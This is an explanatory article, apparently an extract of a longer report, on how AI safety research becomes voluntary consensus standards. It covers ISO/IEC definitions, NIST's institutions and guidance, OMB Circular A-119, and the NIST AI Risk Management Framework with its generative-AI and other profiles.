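# How AI safety research becomes voluntary consensus standards

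## What a consensus standard is and how research reaches one

A technical standard is a document that sets out an agreed way to name, make, measure or manage something. Familiar standards set the dimensions of shipping containers and paper. In artificial intelligence (AI), standards cover topics such as what technical terms mean, how to calculate a model's error rate, and what procedures a company needs to manage the risks of its systems. Policymakers in many countries look to standards because an engineer cannot act on a principle such as "AI should be safe" until somebody has worked out the details. Standards committees are one place where people do that.

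The usual definition of a standard comes from ISO/IEC Guide 2, a vocabulary that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish together. Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, reproduces it in the entry *standard* (2013). Under this definition, a standard is a document that people have agreed on by consensus and that a recognised body has approved. It contains "rules, guidelines or characteristics" that people can apply repeatedly to an activity or its results, to achieve the best possible order in some area. Consensus means general agreement with no sustained opposition on important points, and does not require unanimity. OMB Circular A-119, a US federal policy, reserves the term "voluntary consensus standard" for standards made in a process with openness, balance, due process, appeals and consensus.

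According to a note to the ISO definition, standards should be based on the consolidated results of science, technology and experience. A single new result, even a striking one, is not consolidated, which explains much of the gap between AI safety research and AI standards.

### Papers, guidance, company policies and laws

A standard needs the agreement of people with different interests, and it is valuable because many people use it in the same way. A research paper needs only its authors and, usually, a few reviewers to agree. It is valued for what is new in it, and the next paper may contradict it.

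The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory agency of the US Department of Commerce that specialises in measurement, writes voluntary guidance for industry. It publishes drafts, collects comments and then settles the final text itself, as it did with its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) of January 2023. This guidance closely resembles a standard, and most standards are also voluntary, but the two differ in who approves the text. *The International AI Standards Landscape*, a NIST slide presentation from March 2026, separates the agency's guidelines from standards on the same basis and describes government agencies as one of many groups involved in making standards.

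Writers on AI policy often use the word "standard" more loosely. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) lists "standards" as one of three core functions of the first government AI safety institutes, and includes guidelines and protocols under that heading. It also reports a complaint that the institutes may duplicate the work of existing standards bodies.

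A company's safety policy binds only the company, which can rewrite it at will. Groups outside the formal standards system also write rules that they call standards. ISO's *International standards and "private standards"* (2010) says that such rules may suit their purpose but do not follow the disciplines of formal international standards.

Laws bind everyone they cover, whether or not they agreed. The distinction between a law and a standard is less clear when the law refers to the standard, as NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024) explains for the European Union. The European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards in support of the EU's AI Act. A company that follows a standard the EU has formally referenced is legally presumed to conform, though it may comply with the Act by other means. The European Court of Justice ruled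 in 2016 that standards of this type form part of EU law.

### Four kinds of AI standard

A terminology standard fixes the meaning of words. ISO/IEC 22989, published in 2022, defines basic AI concepts, and its committee has been preparing an amendment on generative AI. NIST lists terms that still need clarity, including fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its faults).

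Test-method standards specify how to measure a property, so that laboratories can compare their results. ISO/IEC TS 4213, published in 2022, does this for classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories such as "spam" and "not spam".

A management-system standard applies to an organisation rather than a product. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation governs its work with AI, but it sets no minimum performance level for any particular model.

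An interoperability standard lets separate systems exchange data or work together. ISO/IEC 25870, a project for which NIST supplies the editor, concerns a common data format for AI incident reports.

Interoperability matters most in fields such as telecommunications, where a telephone cannot make a call without the shared protocol. AI systems mostly run without shared interfaces. According to NIST, this is why AI standards have tended to trail the technology, with committees taking up techniques that are already spreading and agreeing on terms, governance and measurement.

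Measurement has received little attention in AI standards. By June 2024, SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee for AI, had published 28 projects and had 33 more in progress. Three of the published projects and four of those in progress concerned measurement, and none dealt with monitoring how deployed systems affect society. This fits poorly with safety research, much of which studies how models behave in tests rather than how companies should organise themselves.

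### The American institutions

Two parts of NIST do most of its AI work. The Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) studies how to measure the trustworthiness of AI systems and coordinates the federal government's part in AI standards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), successor to the US AI Safety Institute, evaluates the most capable models, focusing on national-security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Under voluntary agreements, developers give CAISI access to some models before release, according to a NIST briefing (2026).

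In autumn 2026 CAISI was renamed CAISSI, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. "Super intelligence", or SI, is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The centre has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and had no permanent director in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

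The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private organisation, represents the United States in ISO and gathers the views of American standards participants. When NIST circulated its draft plan for AI standards, ANSI (2024) sent a coordinated response on behalf of the standards community.

NIST gives itself three roles in this system. It does research before standardisation begins, contributes experts to the drafting of standards, and helps people adopt the finished documents. It also tries to help other Americans do all three. Its research includes the GenAI Challenge, in which systems that generate synthetic content compete against systems that try to detect it, and NIST learns how to measure both. Its staff take part in more than a dozen drafting projects, mostly in SC 42. Its help with adoption includes "crosswalks", tables that match the contents of the AI RMF to those of other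 frameworks and standards.

Some of NIST's aims are in tension. CAISSI's published mission includes helping to ensure "U.S. dominance of international SI standards", but the 2024 plan argued that organisations around the world will adopt a standard only if they see it as neutral between nations.

### The route from a paper to a standard

The usual route has six steps, though a result may skip one or return to an earlier one. The first is published research, including technical studies and pilot experiments that show which rules or measures might be worth standardizing. Most results go no further, often because nobody takes them to a standards body. NIST observes that many academics and practitioners at AI conferences know little about standards, and it urges employers to give staff time and incentives to take part in standards work.

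Next, somebody has to turn scattered findings into a text that others can follow. In the United States this is often NIST guidance. For example, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft on measuring uplift, meaning how much access to AI improves what a person can do. The public may comment on the draft until 22 February 2027. SC 42 issues technical reports, which survey a subject without setting requirements. A network of government bodies that CAISI founded in 2024 has published agreed practices and open questions for automated testing, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*.

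Work can sit at this second step for years. In July 2024 NIST's plan cited NIST AI 200-2, marked "to be published", as part of the groundwork for standards on testing. The initial public draft, a four-stage method for designing evaluations, came out in August 2026, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). Politics and money can also interrupt the publication of findings that committees need to build on. By August 2026 members of Congress were asking why CAISI had stopped releasing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, according to ABC News. The centre has continued to issue draft guidance since then.

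The third step is to submit a proposal to a standards body. In ISO and IEC, national bodies, each representing one country, vote on whether to take on the work. NIST hopes to speed up the process with "zero drafts", full preliminary texts that accompany a proposal. A proposal can fail because too few members care about the topic or have experts available. It can also meet organised resistance, and NIST encourages Americans to join coalitions that "push back on ill-founded work".

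In the consensus drafting stage, experts write a text, circulate it, answer comments and revise it until no serious objection remains. NIST says international consensus standards typically move much more slowly than national frameworks, and the technology may change before the experts finish. In GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* (May 2026), Jesse Dunietz, who leads NIST's work on AI standards policy, said the standards community had "barely got our hands around" how to measure and evaluate older predictive systems, at a time when companies were already deploying AI agents. Groups that cannot agree on requirements may publish a technical report instead, and not every report leads to a usable standard.

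Publishing a standard does not oblige anyone to use it, so adoption is a separate step. Users may need datasets, reference software or plain instructions before they can apply a standard, and a small firm may lack the staff to interpret it. Failed adoption is hard to detect because most standards bodies do not track what happens to their documents, and sales or downloads are a poor measure of use. GovCIO Media's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards* describes a proposal by Julia Lane, a NIST associate, for evaluating whether AI standards achieve their goals. The method involves stating in advance how a standard should lead to its intended effects and then collecting continuous feedback. It was still a proposal in January 2026, so claims about the benefits of AI standards have had little data behind them.

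The last step is conformity assessment, in which an auditor, a laboratory or the company itself checks whether a product, process or organisation meets the standard. This step stalls if the standard is too vague to check. An auditor can check whether a company keeps a record of its AI systems' risks. But to check whether a model is safe, the auditor would need an agreed test and pass mark, which only a committee could have supplied when drafting the standard.

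### Which topics are ready

NIST's 2024 plan sorts topics into three tiers based on how clearly experts and users recognise a need, how much worldwide participation would improve the standard, how much the standard's value depends on speed, and whether the science exists or is within reach.

| Tier | Topics | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Urgently needed and ready | Terminology; TEVV methods and metrics; origins of digital content; risk management; security and privacy; transparency between developers and users of AI; training-data practices; incident response | Research on parts of several topics |
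| Needed, after more scientific work or maturity | Energy use; conformity assessment; datasets for testing | Settled metrics for energy use; underlying standards for the other two |
| Needed, after significant foundational work | Interpretability and explainability; the design of joint human and AI decision-making; hardware performance | Evidence about which techniques work, and basic measures |

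Even in the top tier, some AI safety topics may need more work before they can be standardized. Within TEVV, the plan treats general methods and tests for bias as fairly mature. The topics it lists as possibly needing more work include red-teaming, measuring how well safeguards reduce risk, and choosing the most effective tests for safety risks.

The tiers have hardly changed since. The 2025 edition of *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts, 2025) has only minor editorial changes, and NIST's slides of March 2026 repeat the same three levels. NIST can advise that a topic is not ready, but committee members decide what to work on, and they have taken up topics without waiting for NIST to move them up a tier. SC 42 was already drafting a specification on explainability in June 2024, and by March 2026 its series on testing AI included two parts on red-teaming.

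Nobody has a formal test of when a result is mature enough to standardise, and NIST says the community needs to think harder about one. Comparing classification with explainability suggests what such a test would check. Anyone with the same classifier and labelled examples can count the correct answers and get the same figure, and researchers broadly agree on what the figure means. Researchers have proposed many explainability techniques but have not established how useful each one is, or for what. A committee could still write down the steps of one technique, but companies could then follow them exactly without anybody learning why a system behaved as it did.

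On this view, a result is mature when other people can reproduce it on systems its discoverers never saw, using a measure that tracks the property in question. Engineers must also be able to apply it without the discoverers' help. AI poses a further difficulty because a finding about one generation of models may not hold for the next.

Committees can set a standard too early or too late. One written before the science is ready may turn out "unhelpful, counterproductive, or even technically incoherent", in NIST's words, and if a government makes it compulsory, it can hold back innovation for little benefit. By the time a late standard appears, the technology has changed or the largest companies have already committed to their own methods. As a compromise, NIST suggests first publishing guidelines and technical reports, which experts can finish sooner because they prescribe less and require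 less agreement.

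## The federal preference for consensus standards: OMB Circular A-119

Section 12(d) of the U.S. Congress' *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995* (1995) requires federal agencies to use consensus standards where they can and to help write them. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, explains how to do this in *OMB Circular A-119* (2016). When an agency cites a voluntary standard in a regulation or contract, companies may have to follow it, so the Circular influences which standards become binding.

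### The Act and the Circular

Section 12(d) requires agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus standards bodies to carry out their policies. Agencies must also consult those bodies, and must help draft standards when this serves the public interest and fits their mission and budget. An agency may use a different standard if following the rule would be unlawful or "otherwise impractical", but its head must explain the reasons to OMB, which sends Congress a yearly summary of the explanations. Congress defined technical standards to include "related management systems practices", so the rule can apply to a standard on how an organisation governs its AI as well as to one on how to test a model.

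A 1993 version of the Circular told agencies to rely on voluntary standards "whenever feasible", before Congress wrote that policy into law in February 1996, according to the Office of Management and Budget's *OMB Circular A-119* (1998). OMB's reasons are mostly economic. The government saves the cost of writing its own standards, pays less for goods and draws on private expertise.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) revised the Circular on 27 January 2016 and committed to reviewing it within five years, but no later version seems to have followed. OMB's *Circulars*, an online list whose newest entries date from 2023, gives the 2016 text as current. The reporting system was still running in April 2026, when the Department of Energy's *OMB A119 Federal Participation Activities* (2026) offered templates for the department's annual submissions.

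### The five attributes

OMB defines a voluntary consensus standard by the process a standards body uses to write or adopt it, and that process must have five attributes. Because a standards body can adopt existing text, a document that began in a laboratory or an agency can qualify later.

| Attribute | What OMB asks for |
|---|---|
| Openness | Interested parties have meaningful opportunities to take part, without discrimination, under transparent procedures |
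| Balance | A broad range of parties has meaningful involvement, and no single interest dominates the decisions |
| Due process | The body publishes its procedures, gives adequate notice and enough time to review drafts, lets participants see each other's views and objections, and resolves conflicts fairly |
| Appeals | An impartial process handles appeals about procedure |
| Consensus | Participants reach general agreement, "but not necessarily unanimity", after a fair and open consideration of comments and objections |

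A committee can therefore approve a standard over the objections of an AI company or a safety group, as long as it considered those objections fairly. The Circular guarantees an appeal only for complaints that the committee broke its rules, so a researcher who thinks a test for dangerous capabilities is bad science has to win that argument during drafting.

OMB defined these terms loosely. In 1998 it declined to add ISO's condition that there be no sustained opposition to its definition of consensus. It set no quotas for balance and wrote only that the process "should" be balanced, although it made due process and appeals mandatory. It also acknowledged that fees and working methods can keep out small firms, public interest groups and the general public, which affects how balanced a committee is in practice. No office certifies standards bodies for the Circular. In 1998 OMB left each agency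 to judge whether a body qualifies, and declined a request to use ANSI to identify qualifying bodies.

A standard that includes patented technology qualifies as a voluntary consensus standard only if the standards body's policy requires the patent's owner to license the technology on non-discriminatory terms, either free or for a reasonable royalty. OMB also does not count institutional codes of ethics as standards, which probably excludes an AI company's published principles.

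### The rule, the exception and the report

Circular A-119 requires federal agencies to use consensus standards instead of government-unique standards, unless doing so would be unlawful or impractical. Government-unique standards are those the government develops for its own regulations, purchasing or programmes. "Use" covers citing a standard in a regulation, a purchase or other work that serves the agency's mission.

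OMB defines "impractical" broadly. A consensus standard is impractical if it would fail to meet the agency's needs, be infeasible or inefficient, conflict with the agency's mission, or be more burdensome or less useful than another standard. One commenter complained in the 1990s that the definition was too broad, but OMB kept it. Because the agency judges what is more useful, the preference constrains it less than the word "must" suggests. An agency that departs from the rule usually only has to explain why.

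Agencies give that explanation publicly. By 31 December each year, they report to NIST every decision in the previous fiscal year to use a government-unique standard in place of a consensus one. Agencies that buy in bulk may report by category. NIST posts the reports online and passes them to OMB. An agency writing a regulation must also give its reasons in the published notice.

Where no consensus standard would work, OMB tells agencies to consider other standards, including private ones, that meet their needs and are widely used in the market, as an alternative to a government-unique standard. The Act requires an agency's head to explain the use of any standard that did not come from a consensus body, but OMB asks for reports only on government-unique standards. The Circular's 1998 text expressly excused agencies from reporting their use of private non-consensus standards. The 2016 revision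 dropped that statement without adding a duty to report them.

An agency also still decides what level of risk is acceptable. In 1998 OMB distinguished a technical standard, such as a test method, from a "regulatory standard", which sets an overall goal or outcome. The preference applies only to technical standards. For example, an agency could adopt a committee's procedure for attacking a model and set the passing score itself.

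### Federal staff in standards bodies

A federal employee who represents an agency in a standards body needs the agency's authorisation. The employee takes part on an equal basis with the other members, and can join technical debates, vote at each stage unless the law or the agency forbids it, and chair a committee if the members choose. The employee must not contradict the agency's established views and must avoid even the appearance of undue influence. Agencies can also give grants, host meetings and run tests to help a committee evaluate a draft. An agency's participation does not mean that it endorses the resulting standard.

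Several commenters opposed this equality before the 1998 revision because they feared that federal chairs and money would dominate committees. Some wanted OMB to restrict government staff to an advisory role. OMB replied that nothing in the Act limited federal staff to less than full and equal representation, and that the government should not direct the internal operations of private organisations. The 1998 text did say that federal support should normally not exceed that of other participants, but the 2016 version omits this limit. A 2001 amendment, included in NIST's copy of the *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995*, made federal participation easier by exempting standards work from a ban on paying membership and conference fees.

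Other commenters worried about regulation "through the back door", in which an agency could help write a voluntary standard that becomes so common that an industry treats it as law, even though Congress gave the agency no power to regulate in that area. OMB answered that agency staff may take part only where the work furthers the agency's mission. The worry applies to AI, since NIST has no regulatory power but supplies committees with drafts and editors. But standards work is part of NIST's mission, and the Act assigned NIST to coordinate federal use of private standards. OMB's test would therefore permit what NIST does, however influential the resulting standard became.

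### What the Circular leaves alone

The Circular instructs federal agencies and does not make any standard binding on companies. A company also cannot sue an agency under the Circular, because OMB stated that the Circular creates no new grounds for judicial review and no enforceable rights.

OMB did not discuss NIST's voluntary guidance in the Circular, but the Circular's definitions leave NIST free to publish it. A government-unique standard is specifically for government use, whereas NIST writes the AI RMF for any organisation that wants it. But if another agency made the AI RMF a condition of a contract, a supplier could argue that a suitable ISO standard on the same subject should come first, because the framework is not a consensus standard. The government can also still seek commitments directly from companies, as it did in the White House accord of September 2026.

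### An example: testing resistance to misuse

Suppose an agency wants to buy a language model and needs to know whether users could get the model to help them with a cyberattack. The agency must first separate the test method from the passing score. A test method counts as a technical standard, so the preference for consensus standards applies to it, but the agency decides for itself how many successful attacks to tolerate because that is a decision about risk.

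The agency then looks for a consensus standard by contacting standards bodies or publishing a request for information. It finds nothing suitable, though SC 42 is drafting documents on red-teaming. OMB says that if a draft is likely to be practical and ready in time, the agency should join the drafting, or at least follow it, rather than develop its own standard. But the agency cannot wait for the draft if it must choose a supplier within three months and the committee needs another two years.

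With no suitable standard in prospect, the Circular offers several options. The agency may:

- use a suitable test from outside the consensus system, such as one from a university or an industry group;
- write its own test, with or without a process that follows the five attributes;
- ask a standards body to develop one.

These can be combined, for example by using a private test now while asking a standards body to start work on a replacement.

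To choose between candidate tests, the agency considers how much each one protects the public, how clear its text is, how widely others use it, and how much knowledge has advanced since it was written. A test's age matters a great deal in AI safety because people keep finding new ways to attack models. OMB expects test methods that are "primarily empirical" to need less scrutiny than standards with less objective elements. A misuse test is only partly empirical because somebody has to decide which answers count as harmful, and two careful graders may disagree. The agency therefore has reason to examine the grading rules closely.

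OMB also prefers performance standards, which specify the required result but not the method. The agency would specify how well the model must resist attack under the test and let suppliers choose the safeguards. It must also decide who runs the test, and the Circular sets no general preference between a supplier's own declaration and certification by an independent body. The agency weighs the confidence it needs and the consequences of a failure against the cost of checking. This would favour an independent test where misuse could do serious harm.

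What an agency has to disclose depends on whether it is buying or regulating. If it writes its own test for a purchase, it must identify the test to bidders as a government-unique standard and let them suggest consensus alternatives. If it rejects a suggestion, it explains why in its annual report. Purchases of commercial off-the-shelf products, which may include many language models, are exempt from these steps. If the agency is writing a regulation, it asks the public to identify any consensus standard it has missed and, if it finds none, says so in the final notice.

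It is less clear whether the agency must file an annual report when no consensus standard exists. OMB's 1998 text said it did not have to. The 2016 text omits that sentence but still calls for reports only on government-unique standards used "in lieu of" consensus standards, and in this case there is no consensus standard to replace.

If SC 42 later publishes a suitable standard, the preference applies, and the agency needs a reason to keep its own test. OMB recommends reviewing standards cited in regulations every three to five years, or sooner if the technology has changed.

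In this example, the Circular would not delay the agency's first test, because the preference has little effect until a suitable standard exists. So few AI measurement standards have been published that agencies testing frontier AI will probably rely on the exceptions for some time.

### The consortia's objection

The five attributes exclude many of the organisations that write standards for computing. Andrew Updegrove, a Boston lawyer who had represented more than 100 standards organisations, most of them consortia, raised this objection in *Response of Andrew Updegrove to Request for Comments* (2014), while OMB was revising the Circular. A consortium is a membership organisation, usually founded by companies, that develops or promotes standards outside the traditional system. Consortia began to appear in the early 1980s, partly because traditional standards bodies were slow and had to answer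 every objection in writing. By Updegrove's count, nearly 1,000 had formed in thirty years.

Under the 1998 Circular, agencies had no reason to favour one private standard over another. The draft of February 2014 would, as Updegrove read it, have introduced an explicit preference for those from bodies with all five attributes. Each attribute caused consortia some difficulty:

- **Openness.** Consortia usually give their standards away and pay for the work with membership fees. If openness meant free participation, they would lose much of their income. Traditional bodies often do the reverse and earn money by selling the documents.
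- **Balance.** Agencies might borrow ANSI's criteria, under which no interest group should hold more than a third of the seats on a committee for safety-related standards, or a majority on other committees. Updegrove doubted that non-technical groups would join a consortium's working groups even if membership were free.
- **Due process and appeals.** Many consortia settle disagreements in live discussion and keep only minutes. Few have a formal appeals process, which could add weeks or months.
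- **Consensus.** Members of a consortium often argue a question out and then vote. The draft did not make clear how large a majority would amount to general agreement.

Updegrove expected few consortia to rewrite their rules to suit one government, since most have members around the world. Updegrove thought agencies would be harmed instead, because overworked officials would make the easy decision and choose the consensus standard every time, even where a consortium's standard was better and more widely used. Some of Updegrove's clients had reported that, around the time of the 1998 revision, outside parties were already telling officials they had to choose consensus standards. Updegrove also saw a conflict with American trade policy, because the United States was defending consortium standards in negotiations with the European Union.

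Updegrove based these predictions mostly on personal experience and had clients who stood to lose from the change. Updegrove called the values behind the attributes admirable, but favored dropping the preference except for health and safety standards, and accepted that strict criteria for balance may make good sense for those. An AI safety test of whether a model will help with an attack comes from the software industry, where consortia are strongest, but its purpose is to protect the public. By Updegrove's reasoning, it therefore has a weaker claim than a file format to exemption from those criteria.

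OMB made some concessions in the final text. It removed a requirement for participation "at all stages" and asked for access to other participants' views instead of "full access". It also dropped the 1998 rules requiring a body to tell each objector how it handled the objection and why, and then to let members change their votes. OMB made market use a factor in choosing a standard. It wrote that agencies may choose the private standards that best meet their needs, "whether or not" a consensus body developed them, and it encouraged agencies to take part in non-consensus bodies too.

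OMB did not accept the main request. It kept all five attributes in the definition and retained the preference for consensus standards, which it described as a preference over government-unique standards. The final text does not specify whether a membership fee is compatible with openness, though it lists fees among the barriers that agencies should consider. A consortium with no appeals process still falls outside the definition. An agency can use that consortium's standard anyway, but if a consensus standard also exists, an official who prefers the consortium's version has to justify the choice more fully.

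## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework and its profiles

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is NIST's general guide to finding, measuring and responding to the risks of AI systems. It is not a consensus standard, but NIST staff draw on the same work when they help committees write standards.

### From the 2020 Act to version 1.0

Congress told NIST to write the framework in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. NIST began with a public request for information in July 2021, held a first workshop that October and published a concept paper in December. It released the first full draft and held a second workshop in March 2022. The second draft followed on 18 August, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NIST Releases Second Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022). FedScoop's *NIST releases expanded artificial intelligence risk management framework draft* (2022) reported that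 it came with a draft "playbook" of practical suggestions, which at that stage covered only two of the framework's four parts. Comments closed on 29 September, NIST held a third workshop on 18 and 19 October, and it released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023.

On its *AI Risk Management Framework* web page, NIST calls the process it used to develop the framework "consensus-driven, open, transparent, and collaborative". Anyone could comment, and NIST posted the comments online, but NIST alone decided what to do with them.

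NIST promised a formal review of the framework, with input from the AI community, by 2028. Version 1.0 was still current in August 2026.

### One risk through the four functions

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. NIST lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system: it works accurately and consistently, does not endanger people or property, withstands attacks and failures, is open to scrutiny, produces results that people can explain, protects privacy, and keeps harmful bias under control. The practical part of the framework has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST divides these into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, each a short description of something an organisation should have in place. NIST says these are not a checklist,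 and users may pick the ones that suit them.

Suppose a company wants to sell secondary schools a chemistry tutor built on a language model it buys from another developer. One risk is that a student gets the tutor to explain how to make a poisonous gas.

The govern function covers the whole organisation. The company's executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk, and the company trains its staff, keeps an inventory of its AI systems and decides who does what when something goes wrong. Because the company buys its model, it also needs a contingency plan for supplier failures.

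To map the risk, the company records who will use the product and how, including that the users are teenagers and many will work unsupervised, along with what the model can and cannot do. It estimates how likely a dangerous answer is and how much harm it could cause, using incident reports, experience with similar products and feedback from people outside the development team. It writes down its risk tolerance, meaning how much risk it is ready to bear in pursuit of its aims. It should then know enough to make a first decision about whether to build the tutor.

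Next the company measures the risks. NIST suggests starting with the most significant ones and recording any that nobody can measure. Testers might send the tutor 1,000 prompts designed to extract dangerous instructions and find that it complies with four. People who did not build the product should take part in the assessment, and the test conditions should resemble real use. The company then has to show that the remaining risk "does not exceed the risk tolerance" and that the system can fail safely. It keeps monitoring the tutor after launch because students will try things the testers did not.

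Finally, the company manages the risk by deciding what to do about the result. It can reduce the risk with a filter, transfer it, avoid it by dropping the feature, or accept it. NIST also asks the company to consider whether something other than AI would do the job. If the company goes ahead, it documents the remaining risk to schools and students, watches for changes in the supplier's model, and keeps a way to switch the tutor off. It also tells affected people about any incidents.

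The steps need not happen in this order. NIST expects most users to start with mapping once their governance is in place, and to go back to earlier steps as the product or its users change.

### Why there are no pass marks

The AI RMF does not specify whether four dangerous answers in 1,000 is too many. A company that tolerates one would withdraw the tutor, while a company that tolerates ten could launch it, and both would have followed the framework. The main criticism of a framework without measurable thresholds is that a company can do everything in it and still release a dangerous product.

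NIST comes closest to setting a limit in a passage on unacceptable risk. It says that if severe harm is imminent or occurring, or if "catastrophic risks are present", development and deployment should stop safely until the organisation can manage the risk. But NIST does not define "catastrophic" or give developers a test for whether they have reached that point.

NIST says it left thresholds out partly because researchers have not agreed on robust ways to measure many AI risks. Metrics can also oversimplify a problem or reward companies that game them, and laboratory results may differ from what happens in real use. NIST finished version 1.0 two months after the release of ChatGPT, so any pass mark for chatbots would have been based on tests of models that are now obsolete.

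NIST also argues that acceptable risk depends on the setting. A detailed answer about a toxic gas could be dangerous in a school product but useful to a hospital's poisons unit. NIST tells organisations to follow any risk tolerance that a law or industry body already sets, and to define a reasonable one themselves if none exists. Some choices also require trade-offs, such as between accuracy and privacy. A company can measure how much of one it gives up for the other, but not which matters more.

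These are good reasons not to set one number for every industry, but weaker reasons to leave out more modest requirements. NIST could, for example, have asked companies to publish their risk tolerance before testing and then report the results against it. The framework asks them only to determine and document their tolerance, which they can do privately.

The argument from context is also less convincing when the people at risk are not the company's customers. If a model helps someone attack a city, the residents bear most of the harm, yet under the AI RMF the developer decides how much of that risk is tolerable unless a law or sector rule sets the limit. A legislature or regulator usually sets such limits, and NIST is neither. NIST concedes that a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable where nobody has worked out what level of risk is tolerable.

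### What a profile adds

Because the AI RMF is general, NIST expects people to adapt it through profiles. A profile applies the functions and subcategories to one technology, sector or use, and NIST gives hiring and fair housing as examples of uses. Cross-sectoral profiles cover technologies or activities that many industries share, such as large language models or the purchase of cloud services.

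An organisation can also write profiles of itself. A "current profile" describes how it manages AI risk now, and a "target profile" describes how it wants to. The school company might find that it tests its tutor before launch but has nobody monitoring it afterwards, and then plan the staff and money needed to close the gap.

Anyone can write a profile, and NIST does not prescribe a template. Profiles are therefore quick to adapt, but two profiles on the same subject may be hard to compare. A profile could supply the thresholds that the AI RMF lacks, because a profile covers a narrower setting and can reflect the law that applies there.

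### The Generative AI Profile

The best-developed example is the Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1). It covers systems that produce text, images, sound or other content. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 called for it, and NIST released a draft on 29 April 2024 and the final version on 26 July. The profile took far less time than the AI RMF, partly because NIST could reuse the existing structure.

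The profile identifies 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, an online summary, gives the same list in shortened form.

| Risk in the profile | What it covers |
|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Confabulation | False content that a system presents with confidence |
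| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Incitement, threats, and advice on self-harm or crime |
| Data privacy | Leaks or unwanted inferences of personal information |
| Environmental impacts | Effects of the computing needed to train and run models |
| Harmful bias and homogenisation | Unequal treatment of groups, and outputs that are too alike |
| Human-AI configuration | People trusting a system too much, too little or in the wrong way |
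| Information integrity | Large-scale production of false or misleading content |
| Information security | Help with cyberattacks, and attacks on the AI system itself |
| Intellectual property | Copying of protected work, or exposure of trade secrets |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Synthetic sexual abuse imagery and similar material |
| Value chain and component integration | Data and software from suppliers that a company cannot easily check |

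The chemistry tutor's problem could fall under the first or third risk, depending on whether the student asks about a recognised chemical weapon or a dangerous mixture of household cleaners. The categories overlap, and NIST leaves users to decide which apply to them.

Most of the document consists of suggested actions, which run from page 12 to page 47 according to the contents list reproduced in Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance*. NIST links each of the more than 200 actions to a subcategory of the AI RMF and to the risks the action addresses, so a user concerned with one risk can find the relevant actions under each function. Like the framework, the actions are voluntary, and most describe steps to take rather than results to achieve.

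Under one action in the govern function, developers of highly capable models should have, before development begins, a plan for periodically testing whether people could misuse the model for CBRN weapons or cyberattacks, and a policy for responding to the results. The profile's description of the CBRN risk cites the research behind this action, including *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* by Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), a study from the research organisation RAND. Teams in the study planned a biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using a language model. Experts judged how workable the plans were and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups.

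RAND tested models from 2023, so its finding is poor evidence about the models of late 2026. The action is less dated because it tells developers to repeat the test as models improve. But the profile does not explain how to run a study like RAND's or how large a difference should worry a developer. NIST did not address how to run such a study until its 2026 draft on measuring uplift.

### Profiles still in progress

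On 7 April 2026 NIST announced that it would develop a profile for critical infrastructure, which includes sectors such as energy, water and transportation (ANSI, *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure*, 2026). *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a two-page NIST document, describes the plan and gives examples of possible systems, including AI agents that respond to cyberattacks, software that monitors a plant, and autonomous robots with fail-safe controllers.

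The profile is meant to help operators first choose practices for managing risk and then describe what they need to developers and suppliers. A water company, for instance, might know that a pump controller must never behave unpredictably but not know how to turn that into a requirement for an AI vendor. Sheh and Stanley mention deterministic behaviour, explainability, resistance to attack, and "graceful degradation", meaning that a failing system loses functions gradually rather than all at once.

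Some of these needs will be hard to meet. NIST ranks explainability among the standards topics that need significant foundational work, and language models often give different answers to the same question. The profile might help an operator see that a type of AI is wrong for a job, but it cannot provide techniques that researchers have not found. NIST has asked for examples, common problems and existing rules that the profile should match, and has invited operators and suppliers to join a discussion group. In June 2026 the concept note was still the latest document on NIST's framework page.

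The Cyber AI Profile is further along. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is based on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, not the AI RMF. The Cybersecurity Framework is a separate guide whose functions are govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The draft profile, numbered IR 8596, covers protecting AI systems from attack, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. Many companies already organise their security work around the Cybersecurity Framework, so they can use the profile without learning a second structure.

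NIST published the concept paper for this profile in February 2025, held a workshop that April and ran three working sessions in August and September. It released the preliminary draft in December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. Three more sessions followed in April and May. In November 2026 NIST's project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, listed the profile's status as "Reviewing Comments". The new name follows the president's order that agencies call AI "super intelligence". After 21 months, the profile had not reached the next step, an initial public draft, which is when NIST normally presents a complete text for comment.

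### The order to revise the framework

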